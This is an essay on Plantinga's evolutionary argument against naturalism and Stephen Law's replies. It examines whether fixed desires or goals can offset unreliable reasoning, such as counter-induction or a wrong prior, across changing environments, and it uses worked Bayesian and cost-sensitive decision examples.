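# Can fixed goals make unreliable reasoning beneficial across varied environments?

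## How a false belief and an odd desire can produce the right action

The belief-desire model is the ordinary way of explaining what people and animals do. In this model, an agent acts because it wants something and believes the action will bring it about. For example, a woman carries an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. Philosophers of mind, economists and designers of artificial agents all use some version of this model. Because the action depends on both belief and desire, an error in the belief can cancel an oddity in the desire. A man who wrongly believes the sky will stay clear will still carry an umbrella if he wants people to take him for a banker.

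In his 1993 book *Warrant and Proper Function*, the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga based an argument about evolution on this kind of cancelling. His argument and the later work on reasoning and goals that developed alongside it both require a few terms.

### From observation to benefit

A forager sees a bush of red berries, which is her observation. She remembers that red berries have made people ill before and concludes that these would make her ill too. That conclusion is a belief, which is true if the berries would make her ill and false if they wouldn't. She reached it by an *inference rule*, a general way of forming new beliefs from observations or other beliefs. Her rule is to expect the next case to be like the earlier ones. She also wants to avoid getting ill, which is a desire, and desires are neither true nor false. Her belief and desire together produce her action, which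 is to walk on without eating the berries.

Whether the forager did well to walk on depends on the *benefit*, a standard independent of her beliefs and desires. For an evolved creature, the benefit is reproductive fitness, roughly its prospects of leaving descendants. For a machine, it is whatever the designer wanted, such as clean floors for a robot vacuum cleaner. The agent need not want the benefit or have any concept of it. The *environment* is the set of facts that determine what an agent observes and what its actions bring about. In the next valley, the red berries may be safe to eat, and the same observation, rule and desire would then lead the forager to miss a good meal.

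An inference rule is *reliable* if, given true inputs, its conclusions are mostly true, or mostly accurate when they are probabilities. The forager's rule is reliable wherever colour and poison go together. One correct result is little evidence of reliability, since a thermometer stuck at 70 is right in any room that is 70 degrees. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, makes the same point with a watchman whose job is to spot wanted criminals. A reliable watchman recognises most of the wanted people who pass (Marques Segundo supposes 95%) and raises the alarm over very few of the others (5%). We judge him by these proportions over the long run.

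A classic unreliable rule is *affirming the consequent*, the invalid inference from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". For example, someone might reason that if it has rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it has rained. The conclusion is sometimes true, but a street-cleaning lorry may have wet the street instead. *Counter-induction*, which is expecting the opposite of what has regularly been observed, is even less reliable. A traveller who uses it after watching the ferry leave at noon every day for a month will expect it not to leave at noon tomorrow.

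Rules for handling probabilities can go wrong more quietly. Suppose that one passer-by in a hundred is a wanted criminal. That is the *prior*, the probability of a state before an observation. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observation given the state: with Marques Segundo's figures, the watchman sounds the alarm with probability 0.95 if the passer-by is wanted and 0.05 if not. The *posterior* is the probability of the state after the observation, here the chance that a person who has set off the alarm really is wanted. Bayes' theorem gives it:

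0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

So about five in six alarms are false, even with a good watchman, because wanted people are so rare. An officer who hears the alarm and puts the chance that the person is wanted at 95% has committed *base-rate neglect*, because he has based his estimate on the watchman's accuracy and ignored how rare wanted people are.

We can put numbers on desires as well. A *utility function* is a set of numbers that say how much an agent values each outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is. Suppose the woman with the umbrella values a dry afternoon at 10 and a soaking at 0, and carrying the umbrella takes 2 off the value of her afternoon. The true chance of rain is 30%. If she knows this, she takes the umbrella, because taking it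 is worth 8 for certain and leaving it at home is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If she reasons badly and puts the chance of rain at 10%, leaving it at home seems to be worth 9, so she mistakenly goes out without it.

But suppose she also has a horror of getting wet, so that a soaking counts for −20. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so she takes it after all. Her estimate of the rain is still wrong and her horror is far out of proportion to the harm, yet she does the right thing. If somebody had instilled the horror in her for this purpose, it would be a *compensating goal*, meaning a goal that differs from the benefit and is there so that faulty beliefs still lead to beneficial actions.

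The usual terms for machines that learn are slightly different. The *reward function* is the signal that designers build a learning agent to maximise; a robot vacuum cleaner might earn a point for each gram of dust. The agent's *world model* is its internal representation of what its actions lead to, such as a map showing that a left turn at the door leads to the kitchen. Very roughly, the world model corresponds to belief and the reward function to desire. A *fixed goal* is a desire, utility function or reward function that is in place beforehand and stays the same when the environment changes. The human taste for sugar comes close. It suits a forest where ripe fruit is scarce, but children who grow up next to a sweet shop still have it.

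### Paul and the tiger

Plantinga's argument starts from the premise that a creature's beliefs affect its survival only through its behaviour. More generally, Nunley (2005) argues in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* that natural selection does not act on any feature of an organism that leaves its behaviour unchanged. So the survival of a species shows at most that its members behaved well enough for their surroundings. It would also show that their beliefs were mostly true if good behaviour required true beliefs, but Plantinga denies that it does. Behaviour comes from belief together with desire, so many different pairs of belief and desire would produce the same useful action, and in a large share of those pairs the belief is false.

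Plantinga's example is Paul, a prehistoric hominid who ought to run from an approaching hungry tiger. Presumably he would run because he does not want to be eaten and believes that running will prevent it. *Evolution versus Naturalism*, a later restatement that quotes the tiger passage from the 1993 book, describes other combinations of desire and belief that would also make him run away. Paul might very much want to be eaten but doubt that this tiger will eat him, and run off to find a better one. He might think the tiger is a big friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that the way to pet it is to run away from it. Or he might think he is about to run a race, want to win, and take the tiger's appearance for the starting signal.

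The original passage includes another variant, which readers have copied into Goodreads' *Warrant and Proper Function Quotes*. In this one, Paul has a normal desire not to be eaten. He believes that the best way to avoid being eaten is to run towards the tiger, but he also wrongly believes that he is running towards it when he is running away. This version needs no odd desire, because one false belief cancels the other. Plantinga uses it to show that more than one system of beliefs will fit the same behaviour even when desire is held constant.

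All this concerns a single action. Plantinga concedes that it is harder to see how most of a creature's beliefs could be false while its behaviour stayed adaptive, so he turns to errors that affect everything a creature believes. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000), he imagines a tribe whose members think that everything around them is a witch or a demon. They believe that one witch is good to eat and that a certain demon will eat them if it gets the chance. If there are no witches or demons, nearly all their beliefs are false, but they still eat and flee exactly as they should.

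The tribe is a weaker example of bad reasoning than Paul, because its members want ordinary things and correctly sort the edible from the dangerous. Their beliefs about witchcraft don't affect what they do. Plantinga anticipates the objection that such beliefs are roughly accurate. He replies that the example can be altered so that the tribe no longer ascribes the right properties to things either and still behaves the same, although whether beliefs altered this much would keep the content he gives them is a separate dispute. He concludes from these cases that for every true belief that helps a creature, one can easily think of a false one that would have helped it as much in the same circumstances. Adaptive behaviour is therefore, in his words, "at best a third-rate reason" for thinking that the beliefs behind it are mostly true.

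### What the argument was for

Plantinga's larger target is naturalism, which he defines as the view that there is no God or anything like God. Someone who accepts both naturalism and evolution must think that nobody designed human faculties to find the truth. Plantinga argues that once such a person sees how loosely useful behaviour is connected to true belief, they lose their grounds for trusting those faculties and any belief that comes from them, including naturalism. He compares this to buying a thermometer and then learning that the factory's owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes some of his instruments unreliable. The buyer has reason to stop relying on her thermometer even if she doesn't know that it is faulty. As Cross points out in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, the conclusion is about whether one can rationally believe naturalism and leaves open whether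 naturalism is true.

The tiger case is used in one step of this larger argument, which estimates a conditional probability. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that certain others hold. The chance that a card from a full pack is a king is one in thirteen, but given that it is a king, queen or jack, the chance is one in three. Plantinga writes the probability he wants to estimate as P(R/N&E&C). R is the proposition that a creature's cognitive faculties are reliable, meaning that the great majority of the beliefs they produce are true. N is naturalism, and E is the proposition that the faculties arose in the way current evolutionary theory describes. C is the proposition that what beliefs are about, their content, affects behaviour. To keep human vanity out of the estimate, Plantinga asks the question about imaginary rational creatures on a planet much like Earth.

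The 1993 book takes the alternatives to C seriously, even though C may seem obvious. *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism* (Fitelson and Sober, 1998) lists the five possibilities that the book distinguishes. Beliefs might have no causal connection with behaviour. They might be effects of behaviour, or of whatever causes behaviour, but not cause it themselves. They might cause behaviour through their physical form alone, just as a poem read loudly enough can break a glass whatever the words mean (Plantinga's comparison). Their content might affect behaviour for the worse. Or their content might affect behaviour and help the creature survive, as common sense has it. It makes sense to ask whether desires can make up for false beliefs only in the last case.

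Plantinga's estimate for this last case has moved. In 1993 he said that the probability was lower than one might think. In the later restatement he still finds it hard to see that it is very high, but he allows his opponents a figure of about 0.9, or else calls the probability inscrutable, meaning that nobody can say what it is. He then averages over the possibilities. If there is a 0.3 chance that content affects behaviour and a 0.7 chance that it does not, and if reliability has a probability of 0.2 where it does not, the total is

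0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable and means these figures only as rough guides. Once he grants the 0.9, the total is low mainly because the content of beliefs might not affect behavior, and the tiger example contributes little. The claim about Paul is worth examining separately, as a claim about creatures whose beliefs do guide their actions.

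### One belief or a whole rule

Fitelson and Sober object that Plantinga counts conceivable creatures when he should count actual ones. Whether a trait evolves depends on whether it ever appeared for selection to act on, as well as on how useful it would be. Zebras do not fend off lions with machine guns because no ancestral zebra had one, however useful one might have been. Likewise, Plantinga can describe Paul, who wants to pet tigers and believes that running away is the way to do it, but that gives no reason to think such a hominid ever existed.

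Nunley reports Plantinga's reply that the argument does not need every conceivable variant. It needs only that faculties producing mostly false beliefs were about as likely to be among the competing variants as faculties producing mostly true ones. Plantinga finds this a natural assumption, because whenever a true belief is available to an agent, a false one is too. However, this draws a conclusion about faculties from a claim about single beliefs. A false belief that would do as well as a true one on some occasion is easy to find, but a faculty that kept producing false beliefs, each harmless given what the creature wants, would be much stranger.

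Suppose Paul wants to pet a tiger and believes that the way to do it is to run away. This makes him run, so he survives. But if a faulty rule led him to that belief, the same rule will lead him to others, about snakes and rivers, which plants are food, and what his neighbours will do. He can apply the rule to endless observations, so it can produce endless beliefs, and nobody could list them beforehand. To keep him safe, his desires have to produce the right action when combined with every one of those beliefs. His wish to pet big cats is harmless while he believes that one pets them by running away, but it will kill him if the same rule later leads him to believe that one pets a leopard by holding out a hand.

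Plantinga partly noticed this. In a parenthesis in the 1993 passage, he grants that keeping the story of Paul coherent requires other changes in how Paul reasons, including how he changes his beliefs in the light of experience. He does not say what those changes would be. Law (2009), in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, makes the missing distinction explicit. In one scenario, evolution has left a species with certain false beliefs and with desires that suit them, which Law thinks may be likely enough. In the other, it has left the species with an unreliable way of forming beliefs and with desires that suit whatever beliefs result. Law disagrees with Plantinga about this second scenario, arguing that no set of desires could suit all the beliefs that such a method would produce.

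The same distinction applies to an agent that someone builds and trains, with the designer's objective replacing fitness. The question is whether goals fixed at the start can keep an agent with an unreliable reasoning rule acting beneficially as its environment changes.

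## The argument that no fixed desires are enough

In a 2011 paper in *Religious Studies*, Law argues that desires cannot make up for a creature's unreliable rule of inference, however evolution selects them. He applies this argument to affirming the consequent and counter-induction, and more tentatively to memory and perception. His example about affirming the consequent supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws, but the case against counter-induction is stronger than he says.

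### Two hominids on a plane

Law imagines a species of hominid that evolution has made highly prone to affirming the consequent. One member reasons that if jumping out of planes is not safe, then jumping out of balloons is not safe. Jumping out of balloons is not safe, so jumping out of planes is not safe. Another reasons that if jumping out of planes is safe, then jumping out of planes with a parachute is safe. Jumping with a parachute is safe, so jumping out of planes is safe. Both apply the same invalid rule to premises that are true or nearly true, but only the first reaches a true conclusion, and the second's false conclusion could kill him.

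Suppose evolution gives the whole species a powerful wish to die. This protects the second hominid, who stays on board because he thinks a jump would do him no harm and so would not fulfil his wish. But the first hominid, who correctly believes that a jump would kill him, now jumps. Law concludes that no desires would make the rule harmless for the species as a whole.

The example doesn't quite show this, because it rules out a wish to die but not a wish to live. A hominid who wants to live and thinks jumping is safe still has no reason to jump unless he expects to enjoy it or gain something from it. If the species wants to live and also strongly dislikes falling, both hominids stay on board, whatever they have concluded about planes. Because they dislike the action itself, their beliefs about safety no longer matter. For the same reason, a hominid who dislikes falling this much will stay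 in a burning plane even with a parachute on his back, and he gains nothing from being able to work out which jumps are safe.

The choice of rule is also open to question. When Law posted a draft of the paper on his blog, one reader objected that affirming the consequent has the same form as ordinary reasoning from evidence to its best explanation, so how often it misleads depends on the case.

### The hominid who wants to die

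Affirming the consequent yields some true conclusions and some false ones. This inconsistency might be why no fixed desires can compensate for it, and a rule that was always wrong might be easier to offset. Law tests this idea with hominid A, who reasons inductively, and hominid B, who reasons counter-inductively.

Both notice that hominids who eat usually go on living and that those who stop eating die. A concludes that eating will keep him alive. B concludes that eating will probably kill him and that he will live if he stops. If A wants to live and B wants to die, both eat. So far, B's false belief and odd desire serve him as well as A's true belief and ordinary desire. Experience won't correct B's belief, because each meal he survives is another case of eating followed by living, which gives him another reason to expect the next meal to kill him.

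Next, both notice that hominids who hunt and forage get food and that the others get none. A concludes that he should hunt if he wants to eat, so he goes hunting. B concludes that hunting will leave him without food and that staying at home will provide it. He wants to die and thinks food will kill him, so he stays at home. He gets the death he wanted, but by starving rather than by eating as he expected.

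### Unforeseen conclusions and conflicting ones

Law draws two separate difficulties from these cases, and the first is about foresight. Reasoning is useful to a creature largely because it lets the creature deal with situations its ancestors never met. The creature will therefore apply its rule to new questions and reach new conclusions, and evolution cannot have equipped it in advance with desires that would make each of those conclusions harmless. A species might avoid this problem by luck, and a designer who knew everything an agent would encounter would not face it.

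Even that designer would face the other difficulty. Law claims that there is no right set of desires for an unreliable form of inference, because desires that make some of its conclusions harmless make others dangerous.

Plantinga observes that for each belief there are some desires that would make it lead to beneficial action. But a creature with a bad rule needs a single set of desires that would make every belief the rule produces lead to beneficial action. The first claim does not imply the second, just as every lock having a key does not imply that one key opens every lock.

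Evolution could not make unreliable reasoning beneficial across varied environments just by giving a creature every desire that any of its beliefs might call for, because an agent's desires are all in force together. For example, a creature might have a wish to live that suits some of its beliefs and a wish to die that suits others, but it could not switch off one wish when its beliefs called for the other.

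This shows that Plantinga's point about single beliefs doesn't support a claim about rules. The claim could still be true, because one set of desires might suit all of a rule's conclusions. To prove that no set of desires will work, one has to find conclusions of the same rule that no single set could suit. Law's best candidate is the case of B and the hunt.

### Odd and even chains

B falsely believes that hunting brings no food. But he also falsely believes that going without food keeps people alive, and together these beliefs imply that hunting will keep him alive, which is true. B stays at home because he believes this and wants to die. His desire to die evolved to make up for false beliefs, but the belief it is combined with here is true.

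In a simple case the cancellation is exact. Suppose that nine in ten of those who hunt get to eat, and one in ten of those who stay at home. Suppose also that nine in ten of those who eat survive the winter, and one in ten of those who don't. Then a hunter's true chance of surviving is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If B reverses what he has seen by swapping 0.9 and 0.1 throughout, he gets

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

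He has made two serious mistakes and arrived at the right answer. But an ordinary wish to live would not save him, because it would make him refuse any food he had, thinking it would kill him.

The same thing happens in longer chains. Suppose an action leads to survival through n links, each following from the one before without any further choice by B. He learns about each link separately and reverses it. With one link he expects the action to kill him, with two to save him, with three to kill him again, and so on. A wish to die therefore produces the right action only when n is odd, and a wish to live only when n is even.

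| What B could do | Why it helps | Links | What B expects from it | If he wants to die | If he wants to live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run from a wolf | Those who run live | 1 | Death | He runs | He stays put |
| Sleep somewhere dry | Dry sleepers escape fever; those without fever live | 2 | Survival | He sleeps in the wet | He sleeps somewhere dry |
| Dig a ditch round his hut | A ditch keeps the hut dry; dry sleepers escape fever; those without fever live | 3 | Death | He digs | He doesn't dig |

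Neither wish gets him safely through all three. The trouble can also arise within a single environment, because the number of links depends partly on how B divides up what he has seen. He might notice, without thinking about food, that hunters outlive those who stay at home. He would reverse that single link once, conclude that hunting is fatal, and go out to hunt because he wishes to die. So the same hominid, with the same wish and in the same valley, hunts or stays at home depending on whether he thinks about food. If he reasons both ways, he will believe both that hunting will kill him and that it will save him.

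Law also makes things easier for B by letting him use counter-induction only on large questions, such as whether to eat. In *On the evolution of moral beliefs*, a blog post that touches on Plantinga's tiger, Peoples points out that even the strangest version of Paul needs many sound beliefs. If Paul runs because he thinks a race has started, he must also know roughly what happens when his foot hits the ground, and must expect his legs to carry him forward today because they did so before. B needs the same kind of knowledge. If he were counter-inductive about his own limbs, he would expect reaching for meat to leave him without it. That adds a link to the chain, and his wish to die would then keep him from eating as well.

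### A separate desire for each link

B's trouble so far comes from having only one desire, which is for the final result of each series of actions. He might instead have evolved a desire for the result of each step. Suppose he wants to die and also wants, for its own sake, to be without food. He hunts because he thinks hunting will leave him without food, but he comes home with meat instead. He then eats the meat because he thinks it will kill him. With these two odd desires and two false beliefs, B now does everything that A does.

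This reply is stronger than it may look. Desires for intermediate things are common, since people want food and warmth as well as survival, and economists have built evolutionary models in which such desires make up for poor inference. The wish to be without food also leads B to do more than hunt. Picking berries and digging up roots provide food too, so B expects them to leave him hungry, and he does both.

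But the two wishes must have the right relative strengths. B believes that if he hunts, he will be without food and so will live. If he stays at home, he believes he will have food, eat it and die. Hunting therefore satisfies his wish to be without food but thwarts his wish to die. If being without food is worth 2 to him and dying is worth 1, he hunts. If he cared more about dying, he would stay at home.

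B then notices that food disappears when people eat it and remains when they leave it alone. Being counter-inductive, he concludes that his meat will remain if he eats it and disappear if he leaves it alone. He expects eating it to bring death, which is worth 1 to him, and leaving it to rid him of food, which is worth 2. So he leaves it alone and starves.

No change to the numbers can fix this, because to hunt, B must care more about being without food than about dying, and to eat, he must care more about dying than about being without food. Evolution could replace the broad wish with a narrower one, such as a wish to come home from a hunt with nothing. B would then hunt and eat, but he would stop picking berries, because the narrower wish doesn't cover them. Broad wishes conflict as new links appear, and narrow ones cover only the situations that evolution prepared for. A long enough list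 of narrow wishes could get B through any particular day, but whoever wrote the list would need to know the right action for every situation on it, and B's reasoning would contribute nothing.

A needs no such list. As Law says, evolution can make reliable inference beneficial simply by giving a creature desires for the things that help it survive and reproduce. Each time A learns about a new link, he uses it in whatever way helps him survive, because he wants to live, and nobody has to add anything to his desires.

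### Memory

Law next imagines a hominid with a bad memory. At first she correctly believes that she will live if she eats and die if she doesn't. Later her memory reverses both beliefs. A wish to die would make her eat after the reversal but would have stopped her from eating before it. Law concludes that no set of desires could suit both the beliefs that go into a faulty memory and those that come out.

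The argument depends on her acting on her beliefs both before and after the change. If her memory reversed everything within a second, before she could act, a wish to die would serve her well as far as eating goes. Even if she does act on both, hunger is a desire that would keep her alive. If she wants strongly enough to eat for its own sake, she will eat on both days, whatever she thinks will happen as a result. Hunger works like the dislike of falling on the plane, and it has the same drawback. A hominid who always eats, regardless of her beliefs, will also eat the red berries that she remembers, correctly this time, as poisonous.

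### Tigers that look like rabbits

Law separates perceptual errors that follow a pattern from those that do not. Suppose a creature facing a tiger unpredictably sees nothing, a rabbit, a chair or a side of beef. Law cannot see how any desires could make up for such errors. A desire to run from rabbits would help only when the creature happened to see the tiger as a rabbit.

Suppose instead that the creature sees a rabbit every time there is a tiger. It then seems enough for evolution to give it a strong desire to run away from rabbits. A reader of Law's draft replied that even this depends on how many real rabbits there are. Running takes time and energy, and rabbits are good food. If there are many rabbits and few tigers, the creature may lose more by running from its food than it gains by escaping an occasional tiger. The consistent error makes this remedy possible, but the creature can't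 treat tigers and rabbits differently because they look the same to it.

Law's own objection is that running away is too simple an example. He describes a group of hominids who must get past a snake on a narrow ledge to reach food. One has to distract the snake while another edges along and jumps over it at the right moment. Law then looks for false beliefs that would make them do this. Perhaps the hominid on the ledge sees no ledge, snake or food, but thinks that a little man will give him a tickling stick if he walks carefully along a white line and jumps after fifteen seconds. He wants to be tickled, and believes that the best way is to eat the stick. He might reach the food and eat it, though Law wonders who would distract the snake. Next time, the food lies across a chasm that the group can cross only by laying a tree trunk over it. If the hominids still believe in the little man and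 the white line, they will walk over the edge.

This argument is weaker than the one about counter-induction. Law assumes that the hominids would form the same false belief at the chasm as they did on the ledge, but a faculty with a more complex pattern of errors might give them a different false belief that suited the chasm. They might, for example, mistake the chasm for a stream and want a log to sit on halfway across. The more situations such a faculty coped with, the more closely the imaginary scene would have to match the real one, and eventually one would start to doubt whether the beliefs were false at all. Law says only that it is "not yet clear" that any desires would work, and he leaves it to his opponents to produce examples.

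He also considers a faculty that is right about some things and consistently wrong about others, such as one that shows a creature the true shapes of objects but puts them in the wrong places. Law has tried and failed to imagine how desires could combine with such a faculty to produce success. A reader of the draft suggested spear-fishing as a real example, because water bends light and makes a fish seen from a boat appear to be somewhere it isn't. The reader also mentioned experiments in which people adapt to glasses that turn the world upside down. But in both cases people succeed by learning to correct for the error. The angler still wants to spear the fish, and doesn't need a strange desire to stab water that looks empty.

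Law likewise argues that if evolution favours reliable memory and reasoning, a creature with partly faulty perception may work out that its senses are misleading it and adjust its beliefs. Its beliefs would then be mostly true despite its faulty perception. He also doubts that this kind of perception would evolve. The most obvious route would start with accurate perception of both shape and position, then add a mechanism that made everything appear in the wrong place and a new set of desires to compensate. Since the creature was already behaving well, these additions would not benefit it. This second argument depends on the assumption that accurate perception came first.

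Compensating goals can leave a creature worse off when it corrects the mistake they evolved to compensate for, a problem Law does not discuss. The creature that sees tigers as rabbits and runs from rabbits might use its good memory and reasoning to discover that some of its rabbits are really tigers. It would then recognize the tiger in front of it, but its special desire is to run from rabbits. Unless it also had an ordinary fear of tigers, which its ancestors had no use for, it would stay where it is.

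### Replies and concessions

Published discussion of Law's work has centred on a different argument. Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, claims that a belief's content is conceptually linked to the behaviour the belief tends to produce. If a brain state, together with thirst, usually makes someone walk five miles south, it is more likely to be the belief that there is water to the south than the belief that there is water to the north. He argues that natural selection can therefore favour true beliefs even if their content has no causal effect on behaviour. Miller (2014), in *Response to Stephen Law on the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, replies to this argument, and Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, take it up with approval. Marques Segundo's 2023 critique of Plantinga does not cite Law.

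The idea that false beliefs cause harm when an agent reasons from them is older than Law's paper, though. Lemos (2003), in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology*, quotes a story by the philosopher Evan Fales about a caveman called Freddy. Freddy is carrying a heavy rock that he believes is light and soft. He meets a puff adder and, believing that light, soft things kill adders, drops the rock on it and survives. He then meets an angry warthog. He believes that dancing on something light will keep warthogs away, so he dances on his rock in the path of the charging animal. B applies a bad rule to true observations, whereas Freddy draws sensible conclusions from false beliefs. In both cases, an error that was harmless on one occasion becomes dangerous when the agent reasons from it on another.

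Plantinga answered Fales with a variant of his example of a tribe that believes in witches. The people in this version think that God created everything, and they can refer to things only in phrases such as "the tiger creature approaching me". If there is no God, all their beliefs are false, yet they behave perfectly well. Law discusses a similar case, of someone who takes everything to be conscious, and concedes that he has not refuted it. This does little to weaken Law's main argument, because these beliefs, like those about witches, make no difference to what anyone does, so nobody needs odd desires to make up for them.

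Law claims only to have sketched some reasons for thinking that evolved faculties are probably reliable, not to have proved it. He also accepts that Plantinga's larger argument can survive without the argument about belief and desire, since Plantinga can still rely on the chance that the content of beliefs doesn't affect behaviour. Law notes that a later paper by Plantinga, "Content and Natural Selection", leaves out that argument, and he guesses that Plantinga may have come to see its failings.

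Lemos describes a simple counterexample to the claim that no desires could make an unreliable rule work, and presents it as something Plantinga might say. In this example, birds take any noise other than birdsong as a sign of danger and fly away. Most noises are harmless, so most of their beliefs about danger are false. Yet an ordinary desire to avoid danger is enough for them to do well, provided they have enough quiet to feed and mate. Lemos grants that such birds may get on quite well, but doubts that humans would. If our ancestors had fled from every noise, he argues, a mutation that gave some of them a more accurate sense of danger would have given them more time to find food, shelter and mates, and so made them more likely to reproduce. That may be so, but an unreliable rule can still be good enough for the birds to live by. Their success does depend on their surroundings, however,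 since they would hardly ever land if someone built a road beside their wood.

One reader of Law's draft made the more general point that a faulty rule can survive natural selection if it works with the creature's desires in the environment where they evolved, even if it fails elsewhere. The human taste for sugar was once useful in this way. Boudry and Vlerick likewise expect evolved beliefs to be roughly true only in the situations that mattered to a creature's ancestors, and possibly misleading in new ones. This point gives some support to Plantinga, who needs only creatures that survived where they lived. It does not help anyone who wants an agent to behave well with the same goals in many different environments.

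The same reader complained, fairly, that Law had given only counterexamples, when Plantinga has to show only that desires could rescue many bad rules, not all of them. Counter-induction and random misperception are extreme errors, and Boudry and Vlerick point out that evolution often produces quick methods that trade a little accuracy for speed. The woman who underestimates the chance of rain and dreads getting wet is much closer to this kind of case than B is, and the story of B doesn't show that her dread will fail to make up for her error.

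## Which errors a change of goals can undo

The woman with the umbrella weighs each outcome by how probable she thinks it is. If she thinks rain is a third as likely as it is, but cares three times as much about what happens in the rain, the product is unchanged. Goals can offset false beliefs because of this multiplication. The offset is exact only while the error stays the size the goal was set to offset.

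### One false belief

Let p(s) be the true probability of a state s, such as rain, and let q(s) be the probability that the agent gives it. Let b(a, s) be the benefit of action a in that state. The agent ought to choose the action for which p(s) × b(a, s), added up over all the states, is largest. It actually chooses the action for which q(s) × u(a, s) adds up to the most, where u is its utility function. The two totals are equal for every action if

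u(a, s) = b(a, s) × p(s) / q(s)

because q then cancels.

The true chance of rain was 30% and the woman believed it was 10%, so the formula triples the value of each outcome in the rain and multiplies the value of each outcome on a dry afternoon by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Having the umbrella is now worth 24 in the rain and 6.2 in the dry, and going without is worth 0 in the rain and 7.8 in the dry. Using her own 10%, she gets 8 for taking the umbrella and 7 for leaving it, which are the true expected values.

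*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives this formula in a slightly more general form. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every value in a given state, also leaves the agent's choice unchanged. For the constant, this holds as long as the agent can't influence which state comes about, because it then receives the constant whatever it does.

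The formula fails if the agent assigns zero probability to something that can happen. A woman who is certain it won't rain multiplies her horror of getting wet by zero, so no amount of horror will make her take an umbrella. For a single belief, the formula also saves no knowledge, because whoever sets the goal must know the true chance of rain and could use it to work out directly that she should take the umbrella. So far, the formula only quantifies Plantinga's observation that for any one belief there is some desire to suit it.

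### A wrong prior

The formula is more useful when one mistake affects many beliefs in the same way. Suppose an agent is wrong only about how common each state is, and judges correctly how likely each observation is in each state. Its posterior for a state is proportional to its prior times the likelihood. Since the likelihoods are correct, they cancel when we divide the true posterior by the believed one. What remains is the true prior over the assumed prior, times a number that is the same for every state and so has no effect on the choice. The goal

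u(a, s) = b(a, s) × (true prior of s) / (assumed prior of s)

therefore works after every observation, even one that nobody foresaw. (This derivation is original here, as are the worked examples below unless the text credits them to someone.) For an error of this kind, Law's difficulty about foresight disappears. Evolution or a designer has to know how common each state is, but not what the agent will observe or conclude.

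The woman's horror of getting wet passes this test surprisingly well. Suppose the true prior chance of rain is 30%, hers is 10%, and she reads the clouds correctly. She ought to take an umbrella whenever the true chance of rain is above 20%, which is when she believes it is above 6.1%. Her horror makes her take one only when she believes the chance is above 6.7%. She therefore goes wrong only on the rare days when the true chance is between 20% and about 21.6%.

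Base-rate neglect is an extreme case of a wrong prior. Suppose that fleeing does an animal 1 unit of harm, staying near a predator does it 20, and staying when there is no predator does it none. The animal should flee when the chance of a predator is above 1/20, or 0.05. Where it lives, one rustle in ten comes from a predator, so the true prior is 0.1. The animal ignores this and always starts from 0.5, then updates correctly on what it hears and smells.

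The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of a predator divided by the probability of none. The animal starts from odds of 1 when the true odds are 1/9, so its odds are always nine times too high. It should flee when the true odds reach 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. At that point it believes the odds are 9/19, which is a probability of 9/28, or about 0.32. With ordinary goals, it flees once its believed probability passes 0.05, when the true probability is only about 0.006, and it wastes much of its day fleeing when there is no predator.

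To correct this, the formula multiplies values near a predator by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and values elsewhere by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| | Predator near | No predator |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Stay | −4 | 0 |

With these values, fleeing is better when 3.8q is greater than 1.8(1 − q), that is, when q is above 0.32, which is the correct threshold.

A simpler goal would work as well. The same arithmetic applies in machine learning to classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that when there are two classes and two possible answers, the four costs, one for each pairing of class and answer, affect the decision only through the probability above which to act. Any goals that set this threshold at 0.32 will therefore work for the animal. For example, it could fear predators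 less, counting being near one as about 3.1 instead of 20, and count fleeing as 1 everywhere.

Elkan also proves that changing the costs has the same effect on decisions as changing the base rate. Suppose a classifier acts on any probability above 0.5 and its user wants it to act on any above 0.05. The user can train it on all the positive (dangerous) examples and only one in nineteen of the negative ones, which makes the positive class look more common. Elkan doubts that this works well in practice, because the standard learning methods he examines respond little to such changes. He recommends training the classifier on the unaltered examples and applying the costs when making decisions. Compensating goals instead build a correction for one particular base rate into the costs.

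### When predators become more common

Suppose the animal moves to a place where predators cause four in ten rustles. The true prior is now 0.4, but the animal still starts from 0.5. It should now flee when it believes the chance of a predator is above 0.07, but its goals still make it wait until it believes the chance is above 0.32.

One evening it hears something that leads it to put the chance at 0.30. Elkan gives a theorem for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into the correct probability at another, provided that nothing but the base rate has changed. Here it gives

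0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22

The animal stays, because 0.30 is below its threshold. On average it loses 0.22 × 20, or about 4.4, when it would have lost only 1 by fleeing. In its old home, the true chance given the same belief would have been about 0.045, so staying would have been right.

An animal with the same bad prior and ordinary goals would have done better here. It flees when its believed chance is above 0.05, which is slightly too often, but it makes the wrong choice only when that chance is between 0.05 and 0.07. The compensated animal makes the wrong choice whenever its believed chance is between 0.07 and 0.32, so its goals have made a nearly harmless error dangerous.

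On arriving in a new environment, an animal that used base rates properly but still assumed a prior of 0.1 would make the same choices as the compensated animal. But it could then notice how many rustles come from predators and revise its prior. The compensated animal neglects base rates, so it would still start from 0.5 however many predators it met, and its fixed goals would keep correcting for the base rate in its old environment.

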